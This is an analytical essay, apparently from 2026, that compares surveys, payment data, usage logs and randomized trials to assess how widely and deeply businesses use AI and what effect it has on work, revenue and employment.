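The 28.2% of businesses that expect to use AI within six months must include most of the 25% that already use it, because the bureau puts that question to current users too. Lichtenberg counted them as "another 28.2%" on top of current users, which would take the total past half. Six months earlier, 22.7% of firms expected to be using AI by now, so firms have been underestimating their future use.

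Ramp's AI Index is based on payments, so it doesn't depend on people remembering or admitting that they use AI. A business counts as an adopter if it paid any amount for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the September adoption rate as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses. It also describes the McKinsey survey, which collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June.

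*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, covers two more surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks executives about their firms in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, and economists ask workers about themselves in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Census Bureau has also surveyed workers, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The polling company Gallup has done so too, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

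| Measure | Date | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | October 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | Any use in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp AI Index | September 2026 | Ramp's US customers | Any payment that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | People answering for their organizations | Regular use in at least one business function | nearly 90% |
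| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US executives, weighted by their firms' staff | Any of seven technologies | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers | Generative AI for the job | 41% |
| Census household survey | March 2026 | US workers | At least one of 11 work tasks | about 55% |
| Gallup | July to September 2026 | US employees | At least a few times a year | 53% |
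| Gallup | July to September 2026 | US employees | Daily | 16% |

### Counting firms or counting jobs

The Census Bureau's headline rate of AI use gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a supermarket chain. That is the right way to measure the share of businesses that use AI, but it gives little indication of how many people work at those businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper, used responses from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. The rate was 18% when every firm counted equally and 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

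The gap is so wide because nearly all firms are small and most jobs are at large ones. This table combines the rates in Willison's chart with the distribution of firms and jobs in Allen's note. (The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of four narrower ones.)

| Employees | Share using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
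| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Weighting each size group's adoption rate by its share of firms gives an overall rate of about 23%, while weighting by its share of jobs gives about 34%. The largest firms account for less than half a percentage point of the 23% and almost 23 points of the 34%.

Weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Atlanta Fed's 78% is also weighted by staff and dates from the same winter as the 32%. Allen thinks the biggest reason the surveys disagree is probably that they sample different firms and count different units. But weighting by staff already allows for most of the difference in firm size, and it closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so what each survey asks probably matters more than Allen suggests.

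The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and image processing, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. A factory with a few robots could qualify without using a chatbot. When Allen counts only firms that generate text with large language models, the share falls from 78% to 54%. Some of the remaining gap with the Census figure may come from executives who feel pressure to seem up to date, and some from Census respondents who don't know what their colleagues use. About one in ten Census respondents answers "do not know".

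### Who is in the sample

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) took Ramp's index to mean that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. But the index covers only Ramp's customers, firms that chose a fairly new financial technology company. Ramp's rate is more than double the Census Bureau's, even though the bureau counts the use of free ChatGPT accounts and Ramp doesn't, so Ramp's customers are probably unusually keen on software.

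Ramp also counts a firm whose only AI subscription nobody opened in the last two weeks, and the Census Bureau shouldn't.

McKinsey's respondents are even less representative of typical firms. Thirty-six percent work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey counts an organization as using AI if at least one business function does. A company that large very likely has at least one such function.

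The Census Bureau's sample is the most representative, but only about 10% of the businesses it contacted responded during the winter supplement. The bureau corrects for differences in response by size, state and industry, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It can't correct for firms that answer because they find the subject interesting.

If 20% of firms use AI and 12% of those answer a survey, compared with 9.5% of other firms, the overall response rate would be 10% and 24% of the replies would come from AI users. The small difference in response rates would add four percentage points to the measured adoption rate. The bias could also go the other way if firms busy installing new software have less time for government forms. Changes in the measured rate over time are more reliable than its level, as long as the bias stays about the same and the question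 doesn't change.

### How the question changed

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. In September 2023, it first asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes then, and about 10% by late 2025. The bureau worded the question narrowly to capture significant use, so an insurance broker whose staff drafted their emails with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered no.

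In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It showed adoption among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% in July to about 12% in August. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) had reported that Ramp's index also seemed to level off in the spring after ten months of growth, which made the decline plausible at the time.

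The chart was weak evidence of a retreat. Firms of that size make up about 2% of responses, or roughly 440 of the 20,000 or so in each survey. If 13% of 440 firms say yes, chance alone gives that percentage a standard error of about 1.6 points. Apollo averaged six surveys to smooth this out, but the Census Bureau replaces its whole sample once a year, and it started a new one on July 14, 2025, the same month as the apparent peak. Some of the drop may therefore have come from asking different firms.

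The national rate kept rising, by 3.9 points over the year to September 2025, although Allen notes that growth slowed in the second quarter. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the answers up to October 2025 and found that growth sped up around August 2024, from 1.2 points a year to 4.4. Poleg calls this turning point exploratory because its date was estimated from the same data. A line covering more than a year can hide a bad month, but it's hard to see a lasting decline in the data.

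The federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, and the Census Bureau collected no answers until November 17. When it resumed, it asked a new question about AI use "in any of its business functions", to which the insurance broker could now say yes. The national rate was 17.3%, compared with about 10% before the shutdown, and the rate for manufacturers more than doubled. Joining the old and new figures into one line would suggest that AI use had nearly doubled in six weeks, which is at least as wrong as Apollo's decline.

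Under the new wording, the share of large firms using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, although large firms had been said to be giving up on AI.

The other change came on October 19, 2026. Willison found that the bureau now asked whether businesses "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau made the change to comply with Executive Order 14434, which the White House had issued in September. Willison called the result absurd and wondered whether it would distort the answers. The unfamiliar name might lower the reported rate of use, but the new question also has a longer list of examples, such as pricing and quality control, which could raise the rate by reminding some firms of uses they had forgotten.

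Results for two surveys have come out since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table kept by a consultancy, has 24.6% for the last survey with the old words, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The drop to 24.2% doesn't mean much, because the bureau divides its sample into six panels and each survey goes to a different one. A better comparison is with the same panel 12 weeks earlier:

| Panel | Rate under "AI" | Rate 12 weeks later under "SI" | Change |
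|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the two weeks to July 26, then October 18 | 21.8% | 24.2% | +2.4 points |
| Asked about the two weeks to August 9, then November 1 | 22.4% | 25.0% | +2.6 points |

In the six surveys before the change, the rate was on average 2.5 points higher than 12 weeks earlier, though those comparisons span the yearly change of sample. Any effect of "Super Intelligence" on the national figure is too small to see so far.

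Rates for smaller groups vary more between surveys. The rate for health care and social assistance fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had risen by almost three points in the previous survey. The 0.4-point national increase that Goldman Sachs reported in December, which Lichtenberg cites, equals the difference between 24.6% and 25.0%. If the increase was calculated from those figures, it compares answers to two different questions.

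### What executives report about effects

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) ran the largest survey of executives, reported in *Firm Data on AI*. They worked with central banks to get more people to answer, and surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee.

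The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers, so their own use is a poor guide to that of a programmer who runs several agents at once.

These answers are good evidence that AI hadn't transformed most firms by the start of 2026, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, since few companies could distinguish a 1% gain in sales per employee from everything else that happened in three years. They are also getting old. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion when the survey was under way and $81 billion in October 2026, so nearly nine-tenths of its customers' current spending has been added since.

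The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. American employees asked the same questions expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives in the United States were the most optimistic about productivity, predicting a gain of 2.25%, but that is less than one percentage point a year and far too little to justify the largest data-center budgets.

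In McKinsey's more recent survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit, a share that McKinsey reported as flat. Nearly 90% reported regular use, so at least half of the respondents must work at organizations that use AI regularly without any profit gain the respondents can identify. The 37% is also something of an upper limit, because it includes people who believe AI helped a little but cannot check.

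In the Census Bureau's winter supplement, 95.7% of firms similarly reported that AI had not changed their total number of employees, as Tabarrok notes. The supplement's question about what firms changed in order to use AI may be more useful for judging depth. Of the firms that used AI, 64% had changed nothing, neither training staff nor building a new workflow. Bonney and colleagues also found that 57% of these firms used AI in three or fewer of the business functions the bureau asked about, most often sales and marketing.

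A firm can use AI for consequential work without reorganizing, for example by letting it publish product descriptions without review. But someone usually has to decide who checks the output and what happens when it is wrong. If nearly two-thirds of adopters had changed nothing, most of those firms probably had no consequential AI workflow last winter.

### How twelvefold revenue fits a slow adoption rate

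The Census rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, which is growth of about 45%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over a similar year. The two fit together if spending per user rose much faster than the number of users:

revenue = number of firms × share using AI × spending per user

Suppose 173 of 1,000 firms used AI last year and spent $1,000 each, for a total of $173,000. If 250 of them use it this year and still spend $1,000 each, the total rises only to $250,000. For the total to grow twelvefold, to $2,076,000, those 250 firms would have to spend an average of about $8,300 each.

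The average can hide very different situations, as the last two rows show.

| | Firms using AI | Spending each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 173 | $1,000 | $173,000 |
| This year, if all users spend more | 250 | $8,304 | $2,076,000 |
| This year, if only ten users spend more | 240 | $1,000 | $240,000 |
| | 10 | $183,600 | $1,836,000 |

In the last case, revenue grows twelvefold although 240 of the 250 firms spend no more than a typical user did a year earlier. Ten firms, or 1% of the original thousand, account for 88% of revenue. In Ramp's data, about 1% of businesses similarly account for 80% of spending. Reality lies between the two cases, because Ramp's median firm has also been spending more.

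Anthropic also took business from competitors, so its growth overstates how much more firms spend on AI in total. Adding OpenAI helps. If both companies count partner sales in full, and OpenAI's partners had the same share of its sales throughout, the combined run rate went from about $37 billion at the start of 2026 to $141 billion at the end of September. That is 3.8 times as much in nine months, while the Census rate went from about 18% to about 24%. Spending per user therefore rose about 2.8 times. (This is rough, because the revenue includes consumers and customers in other countries.)

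Surveys of workers provide some direct evidence of deeper use. Gallup found that 8% of American workers used AI daily in mid-2025, as Allen notes, and by the third quarter of 2026 the share was 16%. Daily use has grown faster than the number of firms using AI, but a doubling of daily users can't explain a twelvefold rise in revenue unless spending per daily user also rose about sixfold. Agents could account for that, since they increase spending without adding users.

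Slow adoption and a twelvefold rise in revenue are both what we would expect if a small group of firms were using AI far more heavily and a much larger group were trying it or using it for a few tasks. Slow adoption therefore isn't evidence that the revenue is fake, and revenue can grow twelvefold without the typical firm using AI twelve times as much.

### What the surveys miss

The gap between two Census Bureau surveys suggests a lot of unreported AI use. In March 2026, about 55% of workers said they had used AI for at least one task at work, while about 19% of businesses said they used it. Weighting businesses by number of employees would raise the business figure to about a third. Even if every employee of those businesses used AI, at least a fifth of all workers must have used it elsewhere. Some of them are civil servants or self-employed people, whom the business survey leaves out.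 Many of the others presumably work at firms where the person who filled in the survey said the firm didn't use AI.

Some of those firms might not know that their workers use AI. In the winter supplement, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and Bonney and colleagues confirm that some of this happens without the firm formally adopting AI. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval, but doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives now report so much use. That may be true of large companies, but it's less convincing for the small firms that dominate the Census sample.

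A yes-or-no question also can't measure how deeply a firm uses AI. A software company with hundreds of agents rewriting its product and a café whose owner asked for help with a menu once in the past two weeks would both answer yes. Payments data can measure depth, so Ramp's spending figures are more useful here than its adoption rate.

AI inside other software is the hardest use to count. If a plumber's accounting program starts sorting receipts with a language model, the plumber may not know, and would probably tell the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI. Ramp would record a payment for accounting software. The accounting company's account with Anthropic or OpenAI, like Cursor's, would represent thousands of firms that the surveys record as not using AI, so both sources would make AI use look more concentrated than it is.

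## What paid AI use does to the work itself

Surveys count the firms that use AI but reveal little about how those firms use it. The AI companies' own logs reveal more, as do experiments that give AI to some workers and not others. The logs show that paid use is mostly software work, and that a minority of users hand most of it to agents. The experiments suggest that AI speeds up many tasks, but there is much less evidence that people finish more work as a result.

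### How researchers sort the conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both regularly publish studies of what people do with their models. A language model, rather than a researcher, reads a sample of the conversations and gives each one labels from a fixed list.

For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from February and matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. For example, a request to fix a web page counts as a web developer's task. Adding up the matches gives each occupation's share of use, and the occupation's average wage gives a rough price for the work.

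The task someone uses AI for is weak evidence of their occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages tied to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. A shop owner who asks for help with a contract, for example, adds to the share of legal work even though no lawyer is involved. The Economic Index is therefore a guide to the kinds of work people do with Claude, but a poor guide to who does it.

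Each set of logs also leaves out a lot of paid use. Anthropic's sample of API traffic covers only what customers buy from Anthropic directly, and nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud partners. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes company accounts and Codex. OpenAI notes that because of these exclusions, the data probably understates business and technical use.

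The best source on business accounts is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex logs up to June 2026. All but two of the researchers work for OpenAI, and those two were its paid contractors. They labeled each request by the result the user wanted, not by the steps the agent took. They also compared the labels for a small sample of employees with their job titles, and more than 90% of the engineers were labeled as developers.

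The estimates of task length cover only users with individual accounts. A model estimates from each request how long the work would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, but this isn't direct evidence about what work firms give to AI.

### How much of the use is software

Computing tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in February, more than any other kind of work. Personal use accounted for 42% of conversations and coursework for 12%, and the remaining 46% were for work.

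In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what the user got from them. In chat and Cowork, 17% ended in an explanation, 15% in a document or report, and about a sixth in code or other technical work. That last share is consistent with the 35% for computing tasks, because a programmer who asks why a test fails has a computing task but gets an explanation. The June figure also leaves out Claude Code, where a lot of programming now happens.

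Neither percentage is a good guide to where the money comes from, because conversations differ so much in size. A typical app-building conversation uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many, so building one app uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations. Where customers pay by the token, software will make up a much larger share of revenue than of conversations. That fits Ramp's finding that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending it can classify.

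Anthropic also found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. The link between pay and tokens is loose, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Codex use is even more concentrated. In June, 17.3% of the users on OpenAI's business plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex produced 63.3% of all the output tokens those plans generated. From these two figures, a Codex user got eight to ten times as much text out of Codex as the average ChatGPT user at such a firm got out of ChatGPT. (The range depends on how many Codex users also used ChatGPT.)

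Use is also concentrated within single professions. On business plans, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. A few engineers must be using it very heavily while many don't use it at all. Among legal staff, the average was 1.9% and the combined share 17.6%. Spending is concentrated in a small share of firms, and a small share of staff within those firms seem to do most of it.

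OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

### Delegating work and checking it

In consequential workflows, it matters a great deal whether a person checks AI output before it takes effect, and usage logs appear to offer some evidence on this. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation: directive requests, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, where the user asks for changes until the result is right. The other three count as augmentation, or collaboration, where the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something, or uses it to learn. PPC Land reported that augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations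 in February, up from 52% in November.

Automation in this sense can include work that a person checks. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual has read every version, but the conversation counts as automated. The marketers in the earlier example, who ask for a draft and then rewrite it, would also count as automating, as would a food retailer that published product descriptions unread.

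The measure also depends on how the software works. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call separately. Measured automation in the API data fell sharply between November and February, while coding work was moving to the API. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows.

The June edition contains a better measure, a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided on its own. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. In the median chat that produced a blog post, user and model went back and forth 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. These figures don't show whether the user read the post before publishing it.

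Johnston and colleagues found in June that, over a whole week, 67.4% of Codex users on business plans never had two tasks running at the same time for more than 30 seconds, and most of the rest never had more than two. Axios reported the same month that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once, which would suggest that some people are too busy to check the work. That figure may count something else, such as tasks left open. If the logs Johnston and colleagues used are accurate, most outside users could have watched their agent work, although the heavy users who produce most of the tokens probably couldn't.

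*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The answers to the other two-thirds may have been fine, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere or ignored them. Checking everything isn't always feasible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output.

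### What happens when researchers hand out AI at random

People who adopt AI early tend to be different from people who don't, so comparing the two groups is a bad way to measure what AI does. The newest trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), avoided this problem by choosing at random who got access. In March 2026 it recruited researchers who had not yet taken up coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. The 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

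Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative. They had produced more research than the others, and an automated grader rated it higher. Anyone who looked only at them would have concluded that coding agents lead to more and better papers.

The lack of extra papers is weak evidence against an eventual effect, because a social science project often takes well over six months. The control group also used AI. For data cleaning, 25% of them did, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code, so the trial compared moderate AI use with slightly less. But a project is easier to start than to finish, and some of the extra 14% will never be finished. After the free months, 31% of those given Claude Code paid, which Anthropic counts as revenue whether or not they produce a paper.

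The trial's result would also make sense if AI sped up the early stages of research but not the later ones, such as testing and checking, which then limited the overall gain. That limit can be tight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. If AI made the analysis twice as fast, a researcher would save 13.8% of their time and could do about 16% more research. If it made the analysis instant, they could do 38% more, and any larger gain would have to come from the other 72.4% of the job.

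Researchers do use Claude most for that one activity. It made up 33.7% of the sessions in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 of them, and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. The scientists Anthropic surveyed gave more weight to coming up with ideas and gathering data. (Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing made up over half of their scientists' use, presumably because they studied ChatGPT, which is a chatbot first.)

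In both office work and software, AI seems to speed up individual tasks more than it increases final output. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment in which workers who got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved meaningful amounts of time, especially on email, but showed little sign of doing more tasks or different ones. Johnston and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which large gains on single tasks carried over only partly to final output, because people still had to do the later steps.

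### Developers who won't work without it

The most careful trials of how AI affects programmers come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

A second trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) published the results in February. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Ten developers from the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had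 no effect on speed in either group.

METR doesn't trust these numbers because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

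Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each with or without AI, and four take ten hours each by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total by 46%, from 70 hours to 38. If the developer holds back the four tasks where AI helps, the trial measures no gain.

METR acknowledges that a lower pay rate than in the first trial probably also discouraged some developers from taking part. But its conclusion that the results are more likely too low than too high seems right. The trial also produced, largely unintentionally, some of the best available evidence of dependence. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This dependence is mild, because a developer who dislikes working without AI can still do the work.

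In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody needed. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI that month, but METR considers this weak evidence because some respondents gave amounts larger than their entire estimated pay.

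Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work from only two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR has since changed its method so that nobody has to work without AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The task had one clear measure of success and nobody else had to approve the result, so this is probably close to the most that a better model can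 do for a programmer.

### What happened when a model disappeared

On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 almost overnight. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code fell back on older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until it returned on July 1. In a November paper, Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes the results. Losing the better model barely changed how much of the developers' code was merged (accepted into the project), and five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise that amount. Starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

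This seems to clash with METR's pilot, in which the better model nearly doubled people's speed. The two can both be right if writing the code isn't what holds a change up. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the change and agree to merge it, and Fable 5 doesn't make the reviewer any faster. (The older models also differ, since METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and Hua's developers mostly had Opus 4.8.)

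If the result holds up, it weakens the case for using revenue to measure useful work. Ramp's customers spend most of their token budgets on the most capable models, and may be getting little extra merged code for the money. But a better model might produce cleaner changes or need less of the developer's attention, and neither would raise the number of merges. Two and a half weeks is also a short period, and developers may have merged work that Fable 5 had already done.

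Opus 4.8 was available straight away, so the shutdown didn't test how well people would manage without AI. It does show that depending on AI is different from depending on the best model, much as Spellbook's move to OpenAI showed that depending on AI is different from depending on Anthropic.

### Projects that clients would pay for

Benchmarks based on paid work test whether AI could do a job without help. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects such as web apps, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%, according to Human Progress. Newer models have come out since and probably score higher.

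Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, describes a similar test in which Epoch AI gave six current models real tasks from its own staff. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI does much better on tests with clear right answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But both figures are the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few firms would let a system that fails that often change their payment software.

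### From finishing a task to being trusted with it

A firm needs to know more than the success rate, because someone has to find the failures, and some failures cost far more than the job was worth.

Suppose AI gets a job right with probability *p*, and checking the result costs a fraction *c* of what it would cost to do the job by hand. If a person checks everything and redoes the failures, the average job costs *c* + (1 − *p*), so the firm saves *p* − *c*. The firm could also skip the check and live with the mistakes. If each mistake costs *h* times as much as doing the job by hand, skipping is cheaper as long as

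*h* < 1 + *c* / (1 − *p*)

The table assumes that checking costs a tenth as much as doing the job and that the checker catches every error. It leaves out the cost of using the model.

| Success rate | Saving if someone checks everything | Skipping the check pays if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −7.5% | 1.1 jobs |
| 16.1% | 6.1% | 1.1 jobs |
| 50% | 40% | 1.2 jobs |
| 90% | 80% | 2 jobs |
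| 99% | 89% | 11 jobs |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 101 jobs |

The first two rows show the Remote Labor Index at its release and in mid-2026. The score rose more than sixfold, but a client who gave every project to AI first would have gone from losing money to saving about 6%, which is hardly enough to justify reorganizing. The same increase in reliability matters much more in the lower rows.

When AI goes from 90% to 99% reliable, a firm that checks everything saves only nine more percentage points, but skipping the check becomes worthwhile even where mistakes cost more than five times as much as they could at 90%. A firm that writes product descriptions might stop checking at 99%, unless the descriptions include allergy information. One bad change to a payment system can easily cost as much as hundreds of fixes, so even 99.9% might not be reliable enough to skip the check.

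Checking can also take far more than a tenth. Axios described a researcher, Hall, who had Codex update an academic paper. With little prompting, it collected new data, ran the analysis and drafted the text. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. The student found that the agent had missed some of the data and miscoded some of the rest. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone at PhD level. Benchmark judges who read only the finished draft might have scored the paper as a success.

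In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the March edition, Anthropic reported that users who had signed up at least six months earlier had somewhat higher success rates than newer users. Both editions base the success rate on Claude's own judgment of whether a conversation went well.

### Do firms that buy AI grow?

If AI use changes the work, it should eventually affect how many people firms employ and how much they pay them. This effect is hard to measure because growing firms hire more people and also buy more software, so AI could look like the cause of growth that would have happened anyway.

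The largest study of firms' actual AI spending, summarized in the letter *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), links Ramp's payment data to Revelio Labs workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms. Headcount at firms that adopted AI grew 10.2% over the next two years, and entry-level headcount at the heaviest spenders grew 12%. All of the growth came from firms in the top third by AI spending per employee, and the rest showed no significant change.

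Kharazian acknowledges a selection problem, since firms that adopted AI were already larger, more focused on engineering, more likely to have venture capital and growing faster, but claims that they then grew faster still. Comparing the firms with a control group and with their own past would account for differences that stay constant, but not for something that changes when a firm adopts AI. For example, a start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably hire twenty people and buy everyone a coding agent. Kharazian also found that a firm's funders predict AI adoption better than its industry does, which makes this sort of explanation more of a concern.

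Two details support a real effect. Headcount didn't rise until six to twelve months after adoption, while new funding would probably lead to hiring sooner. The growth also depended on how much firms spent, but this is weak evidence because a firm that plans to expand may well spend more per head from the start.

The spending was also small. Firms in the top third spent about $30 per employee per month in their first three months, roughly the price of one and a half Claude Pro subscriptions. The letter came out in June 2026, so only firms that had adopted AI by mid-2024 could have two full years of data, and OpenAI didn't release Codex until April 2025. Spending $30 per employee per month on the AI of 2024 seems unlikely to have raised headcount by 10%. Much of that 10% more plausibly reflects the kind of firm that bought AI early.

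*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) avoids the growing-firm problem by comparing occupations rather than firms. Edlich and Slok used Anthropic's usage data to split 321 occupations into those whose tasks people often do with Claude and the rest, then compared changes in pay and employment after 2023. In the first group, real wage growth fell by 6.7%, and employment didn't detectably change. They infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

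This design controls for lasting differences between occupations and for anything that affected the whole economy in a given year, but it can't separate AI from other things that hit the exposed occupations after 2023. The results are also odd, because pay growth fell most among service workers, by 24.3%, and the highest earners showed no significant effect, even though Claude does the most work per conversation on better-paid tasks. And since so many people use AI for tasks outside their own occupation, heavy use of Claude for a task is weak evidence that the people employed to do it are using AI or competing with it.

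Neither study found job losses or gives good reason to think the typical firm depends on AI. Both are consistent with the executives' reports that employment has barely changed, though a study that can detect only large effects would have missed a small one.

### Two uses measured against the four questions

Coding and automated customer support are the best-documented paid uses. They differ on the four questions from the background: how often a use runs, whether anyone checks it, what depends on it and how hard it would be to replace.

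**Coding agents at work in June 2026.** The developers in Hua's study used Claude Code in their ordinary work, and the code they merged became part of a product, so other people's software depends on it. Merging is a checkpoint, though how carefully anyone looks at the change varies a lot between projects. Replacing Fable 5 took no time and barely reduced the amount of code merged. Replacing coding agents altogether would be harder. The developers METR studied could still write code by hand, but many turned down $50 an hour rather than do so. By these standards, coding with an agent is a consequential workflow, though no particular model is essential to it.

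**Automated billing support.** Customer service, including automated help with payments and billing, is common in Anthropic's API data. These systems run whenever customers write in, and many replies probably reach the customer before any employee sees them, since Anthropic describes API workflows as far more likely to be directive and to need less human involvement. Some systems only answer questions, such as when a bill is due, where a slight error is harmless. Others can issue refunds, so they move money. Anthropic's logs cover the requests but don't show which kind of system is more common.

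An outage would leave these customers waiting, and the firm would need people to answer them. Most firms probably still have those people, because customer support grew to a sizable share of AI spending on Ramp in only four months, too quickly for many firms to have dismantled their support teams. Within a year or two, firms could lose these people by not replacing staff who leave, and an outage would then be much more serious.

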